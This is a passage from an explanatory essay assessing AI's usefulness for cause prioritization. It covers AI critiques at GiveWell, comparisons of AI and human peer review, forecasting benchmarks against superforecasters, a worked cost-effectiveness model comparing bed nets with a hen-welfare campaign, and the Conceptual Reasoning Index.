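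GiveWell's most recent account, from a podcast recorded in August 2026, is less encouraging. GiveWell said that an AI model, with human oversight, catches errors in its cost-effectiveness models that staff previously had to find by tedious checking, but it reported "more limited success" in using AI to critique its research. One likely reason is that a reviewer can quickly confirm a spreadsheet mistake but has to investigate whether, for example, housing quality undermines the case for malaria nets.

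GiveWell's *How We're Searching for the Best Ways to Help in 2026* (2026) sets out plans to add substantially to a staff of 60 researchers while also using AI. It lists AI tools for critical literature reviews and for vetting, along with a system for tracking how well AI does GiveWell's work. The top priority of the team running the AI work is training the new researchers.

### How AI reviewers compare with human ones

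GiveWell never had outside experts produce critiques for comparison. Studies of academic peer review do compare AI with human reviewers, and their results for AI are more favourable than GiveWell's. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some of the criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and others from AI agents with access to the papers' supplementary files and code. The scientists spent 469 hours judging whether each criticism was correct and important, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

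An agent using GPT-5.2 scored 60.0 percent on a composite of the three, against 48.2 percent for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. Agents using Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did about as well as the top-rated human. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than that human, but their correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported.

In Kim and colleagues' study, 60 percent of the AI criticisms passed, compared with only 15 percent in GiveWell's. GPT-5.2 is newer than the models GiveWell tested, which may partly explain the gap, but the tasks also differed. Kim and colleagues allowed the AI reviewers at most five criticisms per paper, while GiveWell asked for 15, and it is easier to keep quality high in a short list. (The human reviews averaged almost nine criticisms, so the study's comparison between AI and human reviewers probably favours the AI.) GiveWell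 also set a higher bar. Kim and colleagues counted a criticism of a *Nature* paper if it was correct, significant and well supported, whereas GiveWell wanted criticisms that could change its conclusion and that its report did not already cover.

Across these trials, AI reviewers are poor at telling which problems matter. Kim and colleagues list 16 recurring faults that the human reviewers did not share, including being overly critical of minor issues, having limited knowledge of subfields and losing track of material spread over several files. The organisers of AAAI-26, a large AI conference, generated AI reviews of its submissions in less than 24 hours. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) draws on 5,834 survey responses about these reviews from authors, reviewers and committee members. Respondents preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy,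 but complained that the AI reviews were too long and had difficulty ranking issues by significance. This is a problem for cause prioritization because a list of valid objections is not much use to donors who can't tell which ones should change their funding decisions.

None of these results shows how many problems the AI reviewers miss. Litvak (2026) measured this in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* by planting 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and running the papers through frontier models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper instead of inserting a mistake. AI can sometimes catch omissions, as the malnutrition critique showed, but they may well be harder to notice than a wrong number.

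Litvak did not count false alarms, so the 93 is weaker support for using several systems at once than it looks. Combining systems also combines their false alarms. At GiveWell's pace of an hour for about 15 critiques, reading the output of five systems could take most of a working day. Different AI reviewers also repeat each other more than people do. Kim and colleagues found that pairs of AI reviewers overlapped on 21 percent of their criticisms, compared with 3 percent for pairs of humans. About a quarter of the AI criticisms had not been raised by any human, so a mix of people and AI would produce the most varied objections.

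### Rating research for global priorities

Of these comparisons, the closest to cause prioritization comes from the Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate economics and social-science papers relevant to global priorities and publishes the results. In *Just Ask the Model*, Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026) used a single prompt to have GPT-5 Pro rate 45 papers that the experts had already rated with the same scoring guide.

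Rank correlation measures agreement between two raters. It is 1 when they put the papers in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. On overall quality, two human experts had a rank correlation of 0.43. GPT-5 Pro had a correlation of 0.44 with a human expert, after correcting for the use of averaged human scores in the comparison. The model costs several dollars per paper, a tiny fraction of what an expert costs.

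The experts agree so little with each other that it is a low bar for the model to agree with them equally well. On some papers, their scores were 30 to 40 points apart on a 100-point scale. The estimates are also imprecise because they are based on only 45 papers, and Klotzbücher and colleagues could not rule out that the model had seen some of the papers, or discussions of them, in training.

GPT-5 Pro also scored papers higher than the experts did, with an average of 80.6 against their 74.2. Its scores were bunched closer to the middle, which is a serious fault if the purpose is to find the few outstanding papers. Its written critiques covered nearly all the experts' main concerns for some papers but missed important ones for others. Another OpenAI model matched the critiques to the experts' concerns, so this finding still needs human confirmation.

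The Unjournal also uses AI to decide which papers deserve an expert evaluation. Its dashboard, announced in *Unjournal AI-assisted research prioritization dashboard (very early prototype)*, collects new papers from sources such as economics working-paper series and links on the EA Forum. Models from the GPT-5.4 family then score each paper on its relevance to decisions, its prominence, the value of evaluating it now and the potential of its methods. The Unjournal warned that the scores were not yet well calibrated and many suggestions were mediocre.

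In a later update, the Unjournal reported that it had started combining the AI's scores with human ratings where it has them, using weights it describes as ad hoc. It stresses that the scores estimate the value of giving a paper more attention, not the paper's quality. The tool now also links 363 papers to one or more of about 286 forum posts, comments and questions that the Unjournal considers important for decisions. Linking papers to questions may be more useful than scoring them, because a researcher can tell fairly quickly whether a paper bears on a question, but would need to commission an evaluation to find out whether the paper deserved one.

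### Can AI write a reliable literature review?

Philosophy makes up a large part of cause prioritization, and it has its own literature-review tool. The philosophers Johannes Himmelreich and Marco Meyer announced PhilLit on the philosophy news site Daily Nous in February 2026. As they explain in *Can AI Write a Useful Philosophical Literature Review?*, a user gives it a question and gets back an overview of 3,000 to 4,000 words, organised around the main positions in the debate, with an annotated bibliography. They intend the overview as a guide to what to read, not as text for a paper.

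PhilLit runs on Claude and searches academic sources, including the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and PhilPapers, an index of philosophical work. It then checks each title, author, journal and page range against bibliographic databases and deletes any detail it can't confirm. Himmelreich and Meyer put the average cost at $9 to $13 per review. The philosopher Richard Chappell, who welcomed the tool, reported in the comments that his first attempt cost a little over $20. A setup problem, which Claude detected too late, had also left the research agents without one of their search services. Other commenters objected to the whole idea, arguing that reading is part of doing philosophy.

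PhilLit's citation check should stop it from listing papers that don't exist, but it doesn't establish that the overview describes a real paper's argument correctly or includes the papers that matter. Himmelreich and Meyer say they don't know how well PhilLit does on these points. When they announced the tool, they were recruiting philosophers for two validation studies.

Comparisons in other fields suggest what such studies might find. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), specialists compared summaries written by people with summaries from GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, and commented that the AI summaries quoted their sources accurately but sometimes repeated incorrect information from them. A citation check like PhilLit's would not catch those errors, because the sources exist and the quotations are accurate. GPT-4o is now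 an old model, but judging whether a source is trustworthy is a different skill from quoting it accurately.

*Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) compares several versions of one review. For the "push button" version, Claude rated a set of papers for relevance and wrote 1,500 words on those it rated highest. For another version, a person chose the papers and Claude wrote the text. The push-button review seemed competent at first sight, but the most noticeable problem with both versions was that they discussed the papers in general terms. Since this happened even when a person carefully selected the papers, the problem seems to be in the writing, or in how closely the model engages with what it reads. Such a review would be of little use to a philosopher looking for the exact premise on which two authors disagree.

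People who know a field can correct such faults, but *LLMs for Academic Workflows* (2026), an evaluation of AI-generated literature reviews, notes that non-experts may lack the knowledge to judge what they are reading. PhilLit is meant for philosophers entering an unfamiliar debate, and GiveWell got the most from AI on the subjects it had studied least. The people with the most to gain from an AI review are therefore often the least able to notice its mistakes. Himmelreich and Meyer plan to test PhilLit on philosophers who already know the topic well. This is the right way to measure its accuracy, but its ordinary users will not have that knowledge.

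## How well can AI forecast and build the models that priorities rest on?

Forecasts are easier to grade than literature reviews, because anyone can compare a probability with what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better.

Suppose a charity plans net campaigns in four districts, and three go ahead. An analyst who gave every campaign a 90 percent chance scores 0.1² = 0.01 on each of those three and 0.9² = 0.81 on the fourth, averaging 0.21. An analyst who gave every campaign 75 percent averages 0.19, and one who gave 50 percent averages 0.25. An analyst who could tell the districts apart, and gave 95 percent to the three that went ahead and 20 percent to the other, averages 0.01.

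If the true chance of an event is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term is luck that no forecaster can remove. The second is the penalty for getting the probability wrong, and it is smallest when forecasters report what they believe.

### AI against the best human forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have predicted events unusually well. Software generates half of the questions from data such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and more of these concern one-off events. In autumn 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is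 better).

By July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model analyse their reasoning. It also ranked above the median superforecaster forecast on ForecastBench's market questions, where AI had previously lagged.

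The superforecasters in this comparison made their predictions in July 2024 and answered different questions from the latest systems, so the result relies on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that these superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although experiments have found that teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasting, but the objection is fair. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

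The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem by having people and AI systems ("bots") answer the same questions at the same time. It combines the forecasts of ten professionals, whom it calls Pros, and compares them with the combined forecasts of the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions. The bots can't see the Pros' answers. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score against the Pros in each season, where zero would mean that the two teams did equally well:

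| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The best individual human forecasters still have a slight edge over the bots. Four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so anyone who wants forecasts of this quality has to know which bots are good. In the spring, for the first time, none of the simple bots that Metaculus builds from standard models reached the top ten. More elaborate systems took all ten places.

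The questions were short-term. According to Metaculus, all 297 questions in the spring tournament resolved between January and May. They included how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. The bots did better than the Pros on numerical questions and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, though the samples were small.

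### How much comes from the market price?

Forecasters answering ForecastBench's market questions can see a recent price from the source market, so they can simply copy it, answering 36 percent if traders put an event at 36 percent. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of more than 420,000 forecasts, Dominus (2026) calculated how well copying would score. It would get about 71 on ForecastBench's index, which converts Brier scores so that 100 is perfect and always answering 50 percent scores 50. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6, but after correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found no entry, human or AI, that clearly beat the market price. Of the 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price.

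ForecastBench also runs its own standard models with and without the market price. They score 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, which is hardly better than guessing. These models lack the search tools of the leading systems, so 51.5 probably understates what AI can do without a price. It is still the most worrying number here for cause prioritization, because no market sets a price on how many people a new vaccine programme will reach, let alone on the effects of a grant for AI safety research.

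Asking several models is only a partial remedy. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding and Guo, 2026) tested four leading general-purpose models, which researched and forecast all 104 matches. None had a better Brier score than the betting market. All four picked the same most likely result in 92 percent of matches, so a donor who finds that four models agree has learned much less than if four independent experts had agreed.

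### Picking winners

Funders often have to rank proposals based on what applicants write about themselves. Felipe Csaszar of the University of Michigan and two colleagues tested language models on a similar task, using 30 technology projects that were still raising money from the public (Smelser, 2026, *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*). All had launched after the models' training data ended, so no model could have read how they turned out. The models compared the projects two at a time and predicted which would raise more, with every pair shown in both orders, making 870 comparisons. As a benchmark, 346 managers and three investors with business degrees made predictions.

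The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked the winner in nearly four out of five pairs, while the best human result was about three in five. The model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the final ranking, but with only 30 projects, that figure is consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. Choosing the best of several models also tends to overstate its skill slightly, because its score is likely to include some luck. Csaszar cautions that the setting was limited and that business strategy, unlike chess, has no recognised human champion for AI to beat.

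Combining human and AI judgements gave worse results than using the AI alone. If that holds for grant proposals, a foundation whose staff adjust an AI's rankings could be making them worse, and it would need to know the projects' outcomes to find out. A crowdfunding campaign's outcome, the dollars raised, is known within weeks. But for most charitable projects, funders want to predict how much good the project will do, and a project can raise a lot of money without doing any good.

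### Forecasts over decades

AI can also forecast distant events at low cost. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) used a system from the company FutureSearch to estimate how likely it was that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The question came from a philanthropic project that aims to end the common cold. After five minutes and $8 in fees, the system produced an estimate of 7 percent, citing 212 sources. Its analysis included three considerations: more than 200 viruses cause colds, many people wouldn't bother with a daily nasal spray for a mild illness, and nobody measures the number of colds well enough to confirm a halving. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 percent.

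A foundation would once have needed weeks and thousands of dollars to get a comparable opinion. But three similar answers don't show that 7 percent is right, because all three forecasters could be making the same mistake, and nobody can score them until 2040. Alexander rejected another of these forecasts, in which the two systems gave a 1 percent and a 2.2 percent chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, verified by checks on data centres. He thought such a question was probably outside the range where AI forecasters are good, and admitted that it was awkward to conclude this the first time they challenged his view.

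Short-term accuracy does not always show whose long-term forecasts to trust. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast threats to humanity, and the two groups disagreed widely about the chance of extinction by 2100. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the groups were about equally accurate on the 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, which gave no reason to trust one group over the other about 2100. Likewise, if AI forecasters match superforecasters over three months, we still don't know whose forecasts about 2100 to trust.

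Brier scores also barely penalize large relative errors in very small probabilities. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 percent, rather than the 0.1 percent that Greaves and MacAskill assumed, AI safety work is worth ten times as much as they calculated. But by the formula above, a forecast of 0.1 percent when the true probability is 1 percent worsens the expected Brier score by only (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008. The gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in 2025 was about 250 times as large. A system could therefore top every leaderboard that uses Brier scores and still be wrong by a factor of ten about the probabilities that longtermist calculations depend on most.

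A scoring rule that penalizes overconfidence more heavily helps a little, but the main obstacle to checking very low forecasts is that too few of the events happen. Of 300 independent events, about three would happen if each had a 1 percent chance, and most likely none if each had a 0.1 percent chance. Forecasters could build such a record for factory fires or bank failures, but not for human extinction.

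### Forecasts about actions

A donor also needs to know what will happen with and without her grant. Forecasters call questions of the form "if A happens, how likely is B?" conditional. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander describes a test the Forecasting Research Institute ran about a year earlier, in which AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The specialists he spoke to in November expected gradual improvement. They thought AI was still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters, and would not guess how it compared with an average smart person. The Institute was working on a better test.

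Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a donor. Suppose a charity funds nets in the districts where malaria is worst. Of every 1,000 children, 90 die before age five in the districts it funds, and 60 in the districts it does not. A forecaster who knows only that the charity has chosen a district should predict a higher death rate there. That forecast is correct, but it would be a bad reason to stop buying nets. The donor needs a causal forecast, which compares the same district with and without the grant.

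The specialists told Alexander that AI could approach causal forecasts by brute force. In the example, a forecaster could hold rainfall, income, past malaria and access to clinics fixed and change only the grant. Ten yes-or-no factors give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. That is too many forecasts to ask of a person, but a computer can produce them for a modest fee. At least one company tries something like this, though no study has shown how well it works. The method also depends on listing the right factors, because a missing one biases the answer and the other forecasts won't reveal the error.

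Causal forecasts are hard to test. If the donor makes the grant, nobody observes what would have happened without it, and if she declines, nobody observes what the grant would have done. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore experimenting with *Freeciv*, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times, so they can see the decision's actual effect and compare it with the forecast. This could at least show whether an AI understands the difference between conditional and causal questions. It is weaker evidence of an AI's real-world knowledge, such as how the Global Fund would respond to a gap in net funding, which determined how many of the nets in GiveWell's Congo grant were additional.

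GiveWell could in principle learn about that from randomised trials or from comparisons of many similar grants. Such evidence is scarcer for a campaign to change a law, and for an attempt to influence how the world handles advanced AI there may be only one case. (Forecasts of AI progress have their own poor record, with people and AI both underestimating it.)

Fast forecasts could still improve decisions before anyone solves these problems. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) argues that decision-makers have never known what to do with the probability of a single outcome, and that they also need to know why it is likely, what would change it and how the alternatives compare. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, estimates that AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week, which makes it practical to forecast the outcomes of twenty versions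 of a grant instead of one. He also reports that AI forecasters sometimes are overconfident, misapply probability or miss connections that other forecasters would make.

### A model of two causes

Researchers then combine their forecasts in a cost-effectiveness model. Suppose a donor has $100,000 to spend on either bed nets or a campaign to persuade food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. All the numbers in this example are invented except the cost of saving a life with nets.

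At $4,000 per life, the nets save 25 children. If each child gains 60 years of healthy life, the total is 25 × 60 = 1,500 healthy human years.

The campaign has a 50 percent chance of success. If it succeeds, a million hens each spend a year in a barn instead of a cage, a gain worth a fifth of a good year for a hen. The expected benefit is 1,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 100,000 good hen years.

To compare the two, the donor needs a moral weight, w, which is the value of a good hen year as a fraction of a healthy human year. The campaign is then worth 100,000 × w healthy human years.

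| Moral weight of a hen (w) | Nets | Hen campaign | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,500 | 30,000 | Hens, by 20 to 1 |
| 0.015 | 1,500 | 1,500 | Equal |
| 0.001 | 1,500 | 100 | Nets, by 15 to 1 |

Every calculation in the table is correct, and the ranking depends only on w. Ordinary factual mistakes matter much less here. If saving a life with nets really costs $8,000, the weight at which the two options are equal falls from 0.015 to 0.0075. If the campaign has only a 10 percent chance of success, that weight rises to 0.075. The ranking doesn't change in either case for a donor who believes w is 0.3 or 0.001.

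Serious estimates of w differ by at least this much. In 2023 Rethink Priorities estimated how intense different animals' welfare can be relative to that of humans. Its central figure for chickens was about 0.33, with a range of roughly 0.002 to 0.87. In this model, nets are the better option at the bottom of that range, and hens are better by a factor of more than 50 at the top. Further research on chickens' brains and behaviour might narrow the range, but some donors give animals less weight for ethical reasons that don't depend on how much a chicken feels.

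A donor who is unsure about w might try averaging. If she thinks 0.3 and 0.001 are equally likely, the average is 0.1505, so the campaign is worth about 15,000 human years, 10 times as much as the nets. If she measures everything in hen years instead, a human year is worth either 3.3 or 1,000 hen years, which averages about 502. The nets are then worth about 750,000 hen years, more than 7 times the campaign's 100,000.

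Her beliefs and method are the same in both versions. The ranking flips because the average of a set of ratios is not the inverse of the average of their inverses. Philosophers call this a two envelopes problem, after a puzzle about swapping envelopes of money. One response is to keep the human year as the fixed unit, on the grounds that we know what our own experiences are worth to us and are uncertain about the hen's. That argument is reasonable, but it is about value, and a program that checks every formula in the spreadsheet would find no error in either version.

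### What AI adds to modelling

A language model can write a model like this one in seconds, replace each input with a range and run thousands of random draws. Squiggle AI does this from a question in ordinary English, using Squiggle, a programming language for calculations with uncertain quantities. *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, an essay by its developer, reports an impression that results become much better when a language model has some basic prompting and software around it, but gives no measurements of accuracy. The essay also argues that developers can test strategic analysis indirectly, for example by checking its mathematics, looking for inconsistencies or having an AI predict what particular experts would conclude after careful thought.

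Rethink Priorities has built tools for comparing causes. Its cross-cause model covers health programmes, animal welfare and existential risk, and users can change the inputs and see how the estimates shift. Its "moral parliament" tool lets users divide influence among several ethical views and see which projects each division favours. People designed both tools, but they suit AI well because an agent could run them under hundreds of combinations of assumptions and report which assumptions change the results. For the hen model, a researcher would learn that thinking about w is more useful than refining the price of nets.

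A reviewer can check whether the result of such a model follows from its inputs, but no measurement would reveal the true ratio of value between a saved child and a million slightly happier hens. AI is less reliable even at the checkable part than the ease of building a small model suggests. *Benchmarks*, a set of rankings from the AI training data company Surge AI, includes a test of professional spreadsheet work. AI systems have to follow evidence across workbooks, such as a company's financial model or a laboratory's results, and produce answers that a professional could rely on. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the best score, 38.3 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 30.3 percent and GPT-6 Astra 22.9 percent. The ranking does not yet cover Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, and it has no scores for people, so it can't show how far AI is from a competent analyst. The older Gemini 3.1 Pro scores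 10.3 percent, however, so progress has been fast.

Surge AI also tests AI agents on longer assignments. The best agent scores 42.5 percent in finance but only 10.8 percent in tax, where it has to examine a client's records and notice issues the client may have missed. The tax test is strict, since an attempt passes only if it meets 95 percent of the grading criteria, but it requires a skill similar to finding the considerations that a cost-effectiveness model leaves out. GiveWell also found that its AI critics gave unreliable estimates of how much a problem would change cost-effectiveness.

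AI therefore saves the most time on tasks where a person can quickly check the result, such as drafting a formula, tracing a broken reference or recalculating everything with a different discount rate. The inputs to the hen model still depend on field trials of nets, observation of hens and a judgement about how to score what the hens gain. AI can read the existing research on these quantities, but it can't supply the results of trials that haven't been run. The campaign's 50 percent is a conditional forecast, and AI has a weaker record on forecasts of that kind.

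If a researcher asks an AI for a complete model, it will fill in a number for w, and the finished spreadsheet will look as solid as if someone had measured w. A second AI may well suggest a similar number, for the same reason that four models picked the same football results. It would be safer to tell the AI to leave w blank and report the value at which the ranking changes. In this example that value is 0.015, so the donor has to decide whether a good year for a hen is worth more or less than about five and a half days of healthy human life.

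## How well does AI judge philosophical arguments?

Some donors give a hen's welfare less weight than a person's on ethical grounds, while others consider this a prejudice. No field trial will show who is right, so a donor with little time might ask an AI to judge the arguments on both sides. This would require conceptual reasoning, which must rely on argument because evidence is scarce and nobody can check the answers. That ability is hard to test because the testers don't know the right answers either.

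### Grading arguments instead of answers

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by grading arguments. In its example, Alice defends utilitarianism, the theory that we should do whatever produces the most total welfare. Bob could object that our moral judgements about some cases depend on more than consequences, as when people refuse to kill one person to save five. He could also object that the theory has problems if total welfare is infinite. Philosophers disagree about utilitarianism, but they can agree on quite a lot about Bob's objections. The one about moral judgements is more central, though it relies on intuition. The one about infinity is harder to dispute, but it becomes nearly irrelevant if Alice has said that she is only discussing finite cases.

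Because so much depends on what Alice has already said, each critique in the dataset replies to a particular text, called a position. Experts rate the critique from 0 to 1 in seven ways:

| Rating | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of the critique is true |
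| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can pin down what it means |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing to the argument |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one point |
| Overall | How good it is, starting from strength times centrality |

Strength times centrality should equal the proportion by which the critique refutes the position. Suppose the position is that X and Y each have an independent 50 percent chance of being true, and that either is enough for Z. The chance of Z is then 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75 percent. If X is false, the chance of Z falls by a third, to 50 percent, so an attack on X has a centrality of 1/3. A critique that only halves the chance of X has a strength of 0.5, so it refutes the position by 0.5 × 1/3, or a sixth.

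The rubric gives no credit for reporting what most philosophers believe, or for complaining in general terms that a position doesn't justify its claims. It also gives little or no credit for a point that anyone holding the position would already know, such as that a policy might have downsides.

### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One position in the dataset claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, which many philosophers think is impossible:

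1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports what somebody believes and could be true even if nobody ought to do anything. Another critique is that the second premise contains the "ought". If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, including her moral ones, then people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do, which is a moral claim. The experts rated this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

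Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave the bad critique a score of 0.9. In its written reasoning, it concluded without further argument that because the belief contains an "ought", the premise does too. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. Including some rated examples in the prompt led models to reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these errors.

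Extended reasoning made little difference in 2025. Cooper and colleagues compared models by how often they put two critiques of the same position in the wrong order, counting a mistake more heavily if the expert had rated the two further apart. On this measure, random ratings had an error of 0.173 and Claude Opus 4.1 had 0.090, or 0.086 with extended reasoning. Their best guess was that developers train such reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophy.

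A critique can also be entirely correct but weaken a position only a little. Another position is in favor of approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like, partly because it lets them vote honestly without thinking about strategy. One critique is that someone who likes two candidates almost equally and hates a third still has to think about who is likely to win before deciding whether to vote for one or both. Four experts gave this critique at least 0.96 for correctness but only 0.27 to 0.35 overall, since approval voting has other advantages. A judge that only looked for errors would rate it far too highly. AI peer reviewers also have trouble judging importance.

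### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

The dataset has since grown and is now the largest part of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which also tests consistency and decision theory. Researchers at Anthropic and at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published the index on 12 August 2026 (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*).

**LMCA** (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), the current version of the dataset, contains 1,461 arguments against 560 positions. A model rates the arguments. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, its score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the highest achievable correlation is about 0.85, because the experts' own ratings are noisy. If both sets of ratings followed a bell curve, a model with a correlation of 0.7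 would put two randomly chosen arguments in the same order as the experts about 75 percent of the time. This would rise to about 82 percent at a correlation of 0.85 and fall to 50 percent at 0.

A judge can be too generous without lowering its correlation with an expert's ratings. Suppose an expert rates three objections 0, 0.2 and 0.6, and a model rates them 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. The correlation is perfect, so the model scores 100. But on the rubric, 0.5 means a significant problem for the position, so a donor who relied on the model would think the position had three significant problems when it had one. Squared error does penalise ratings that are too high or too low. In the 2025 tests, only a few leading models had a lower squared error than a judge who gave every critique the average overall rating, a little over 0.3.

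**ACCoRD** tests whether a model's beliefs and preferences fit together. Suppose a model puts the chance that AI causes a catastrophe this century (A) at 5 percent. In a separate conversation, the same model gives 8 percent for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe and that a private company built the system responsible (A and B). The catastrophes in A either involve a private company's system or they don't, so

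P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B)

P(A) minus P(A and B) is the probability of A without B, which can't be negative. The model's answers imply a −3 percent chance of a catastrophe from a system that no private company built. Mistakes like this could make a cost-effectiveness model unreliable if an AI agent estimated each input in a separate run.

A model wrote ACCoRD's nearly 14,000 constraints, which fall into 18 types. The researchers checked and approved 567 of the constraints, and only those count towards the index. A model being tested can satisfy every constraint and still be badly wrong. For example, probabilities of 0.1 percent for A and 0.05 percent for A and B together are as consistent as 50 percent and 40 percent.

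**DTBench** has 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, most of them about agents whose choices somebody can predict or who interact with near copies of themselves. In Newcomb's problem, the standard example, you can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor that is right 90 percent of the time has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Evidential decision theory treats your choice as evidence about what is in the closed box, so taking only that box is worth 0.9 × $1 million = $900,000, and taking both is worth 0.1 × $1 million + $1,000 = $101,000. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because your choice can't change the closed box's contents and the open box adds $1,000 either way.

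Questions about what each decision theory recommends have correct answers, but philosophers still disagree about which theory to follow. DTBench therefore also has 130 unscored questions about models' attitudes. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses a similar set of questions. One of its attitude questions asks what to do in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of yourself. One of its questions with a correct answer asks whether someone about to face Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes should wear a sleep mask.

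The estimated ceiling for the whole index follows from the weights:

| Test | Weight | Estimated ceiling | Points towards the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | 60% | 85 | 51 |
| ACCoRD | 20% | 100 | 20 |
| DTBench | 20% | 100 | 20 |
| Total | 100% | | 91 |

### Scores so far

Claude Opus 5 had the best score on 10 August 2026, at 73.6 with a margin of error of 2.1 points. Random guessing would score zero. Most of the shortfall from 91 comes from LMCA and ACCoRD, because DTBench has become easy. Claude Fable 5 answered 98 percent of DTBench questions correctly, compared with 40 percent for random guessing, according to Epoch AI. If Opus 5 did as well as Fable 5 on DTBench, its weighted average on the other two tests was about 68, against a ceiling of about 89.

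Opus 5 beat Fable 5 on the index even though Fable 5 did better on many other benchmarks, so the best model for software is not always the best judge of arguments. For the questions Fable 5 refused, the researchers used Opus 5's answers. The August scores predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. If the trend has continued, the best models now score somewhat higher.

Cooper and colleagues report that scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, with no sign of levelling off. Extending the trend, they loosely estimate that LMCA will begin to saturate around August 2027, meaning that the best models will score too close to the maximum for the benchmark to distinguish between them. DTBench is already nearly saturated, and they are very uncertain about ACCoRD.

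Epoch AI's index of general capabilities has also risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, but the two indices use different scales, so it is hard to tell whether AI is catching up in philosophy or falling further behind its other abilities. Critics and supporters of work to speed up progress in conceptual reasoning still tend to treat this as a relative weakness of AI, as *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* does (williawa, 27 November 2026).

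### The Counterexample Game

Another experiment shows over-generous judging in practice. Philosophers have long tested definitions by looking for counterexamples. In Plato's *Republic*, somebody defines justice as paying back what you owe, and Socrates asks about a friend who lends you a weapon, goes mad and wants it back. *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) had language models do this for 20 concepts, including "game", "expert", "to lie" and "to forgive". One copy of a model received a simple definition, such as "a person you like who also likes you" for "friend", and described a case the definition got wrong. Another copy repaired the definition, and the process repeated.

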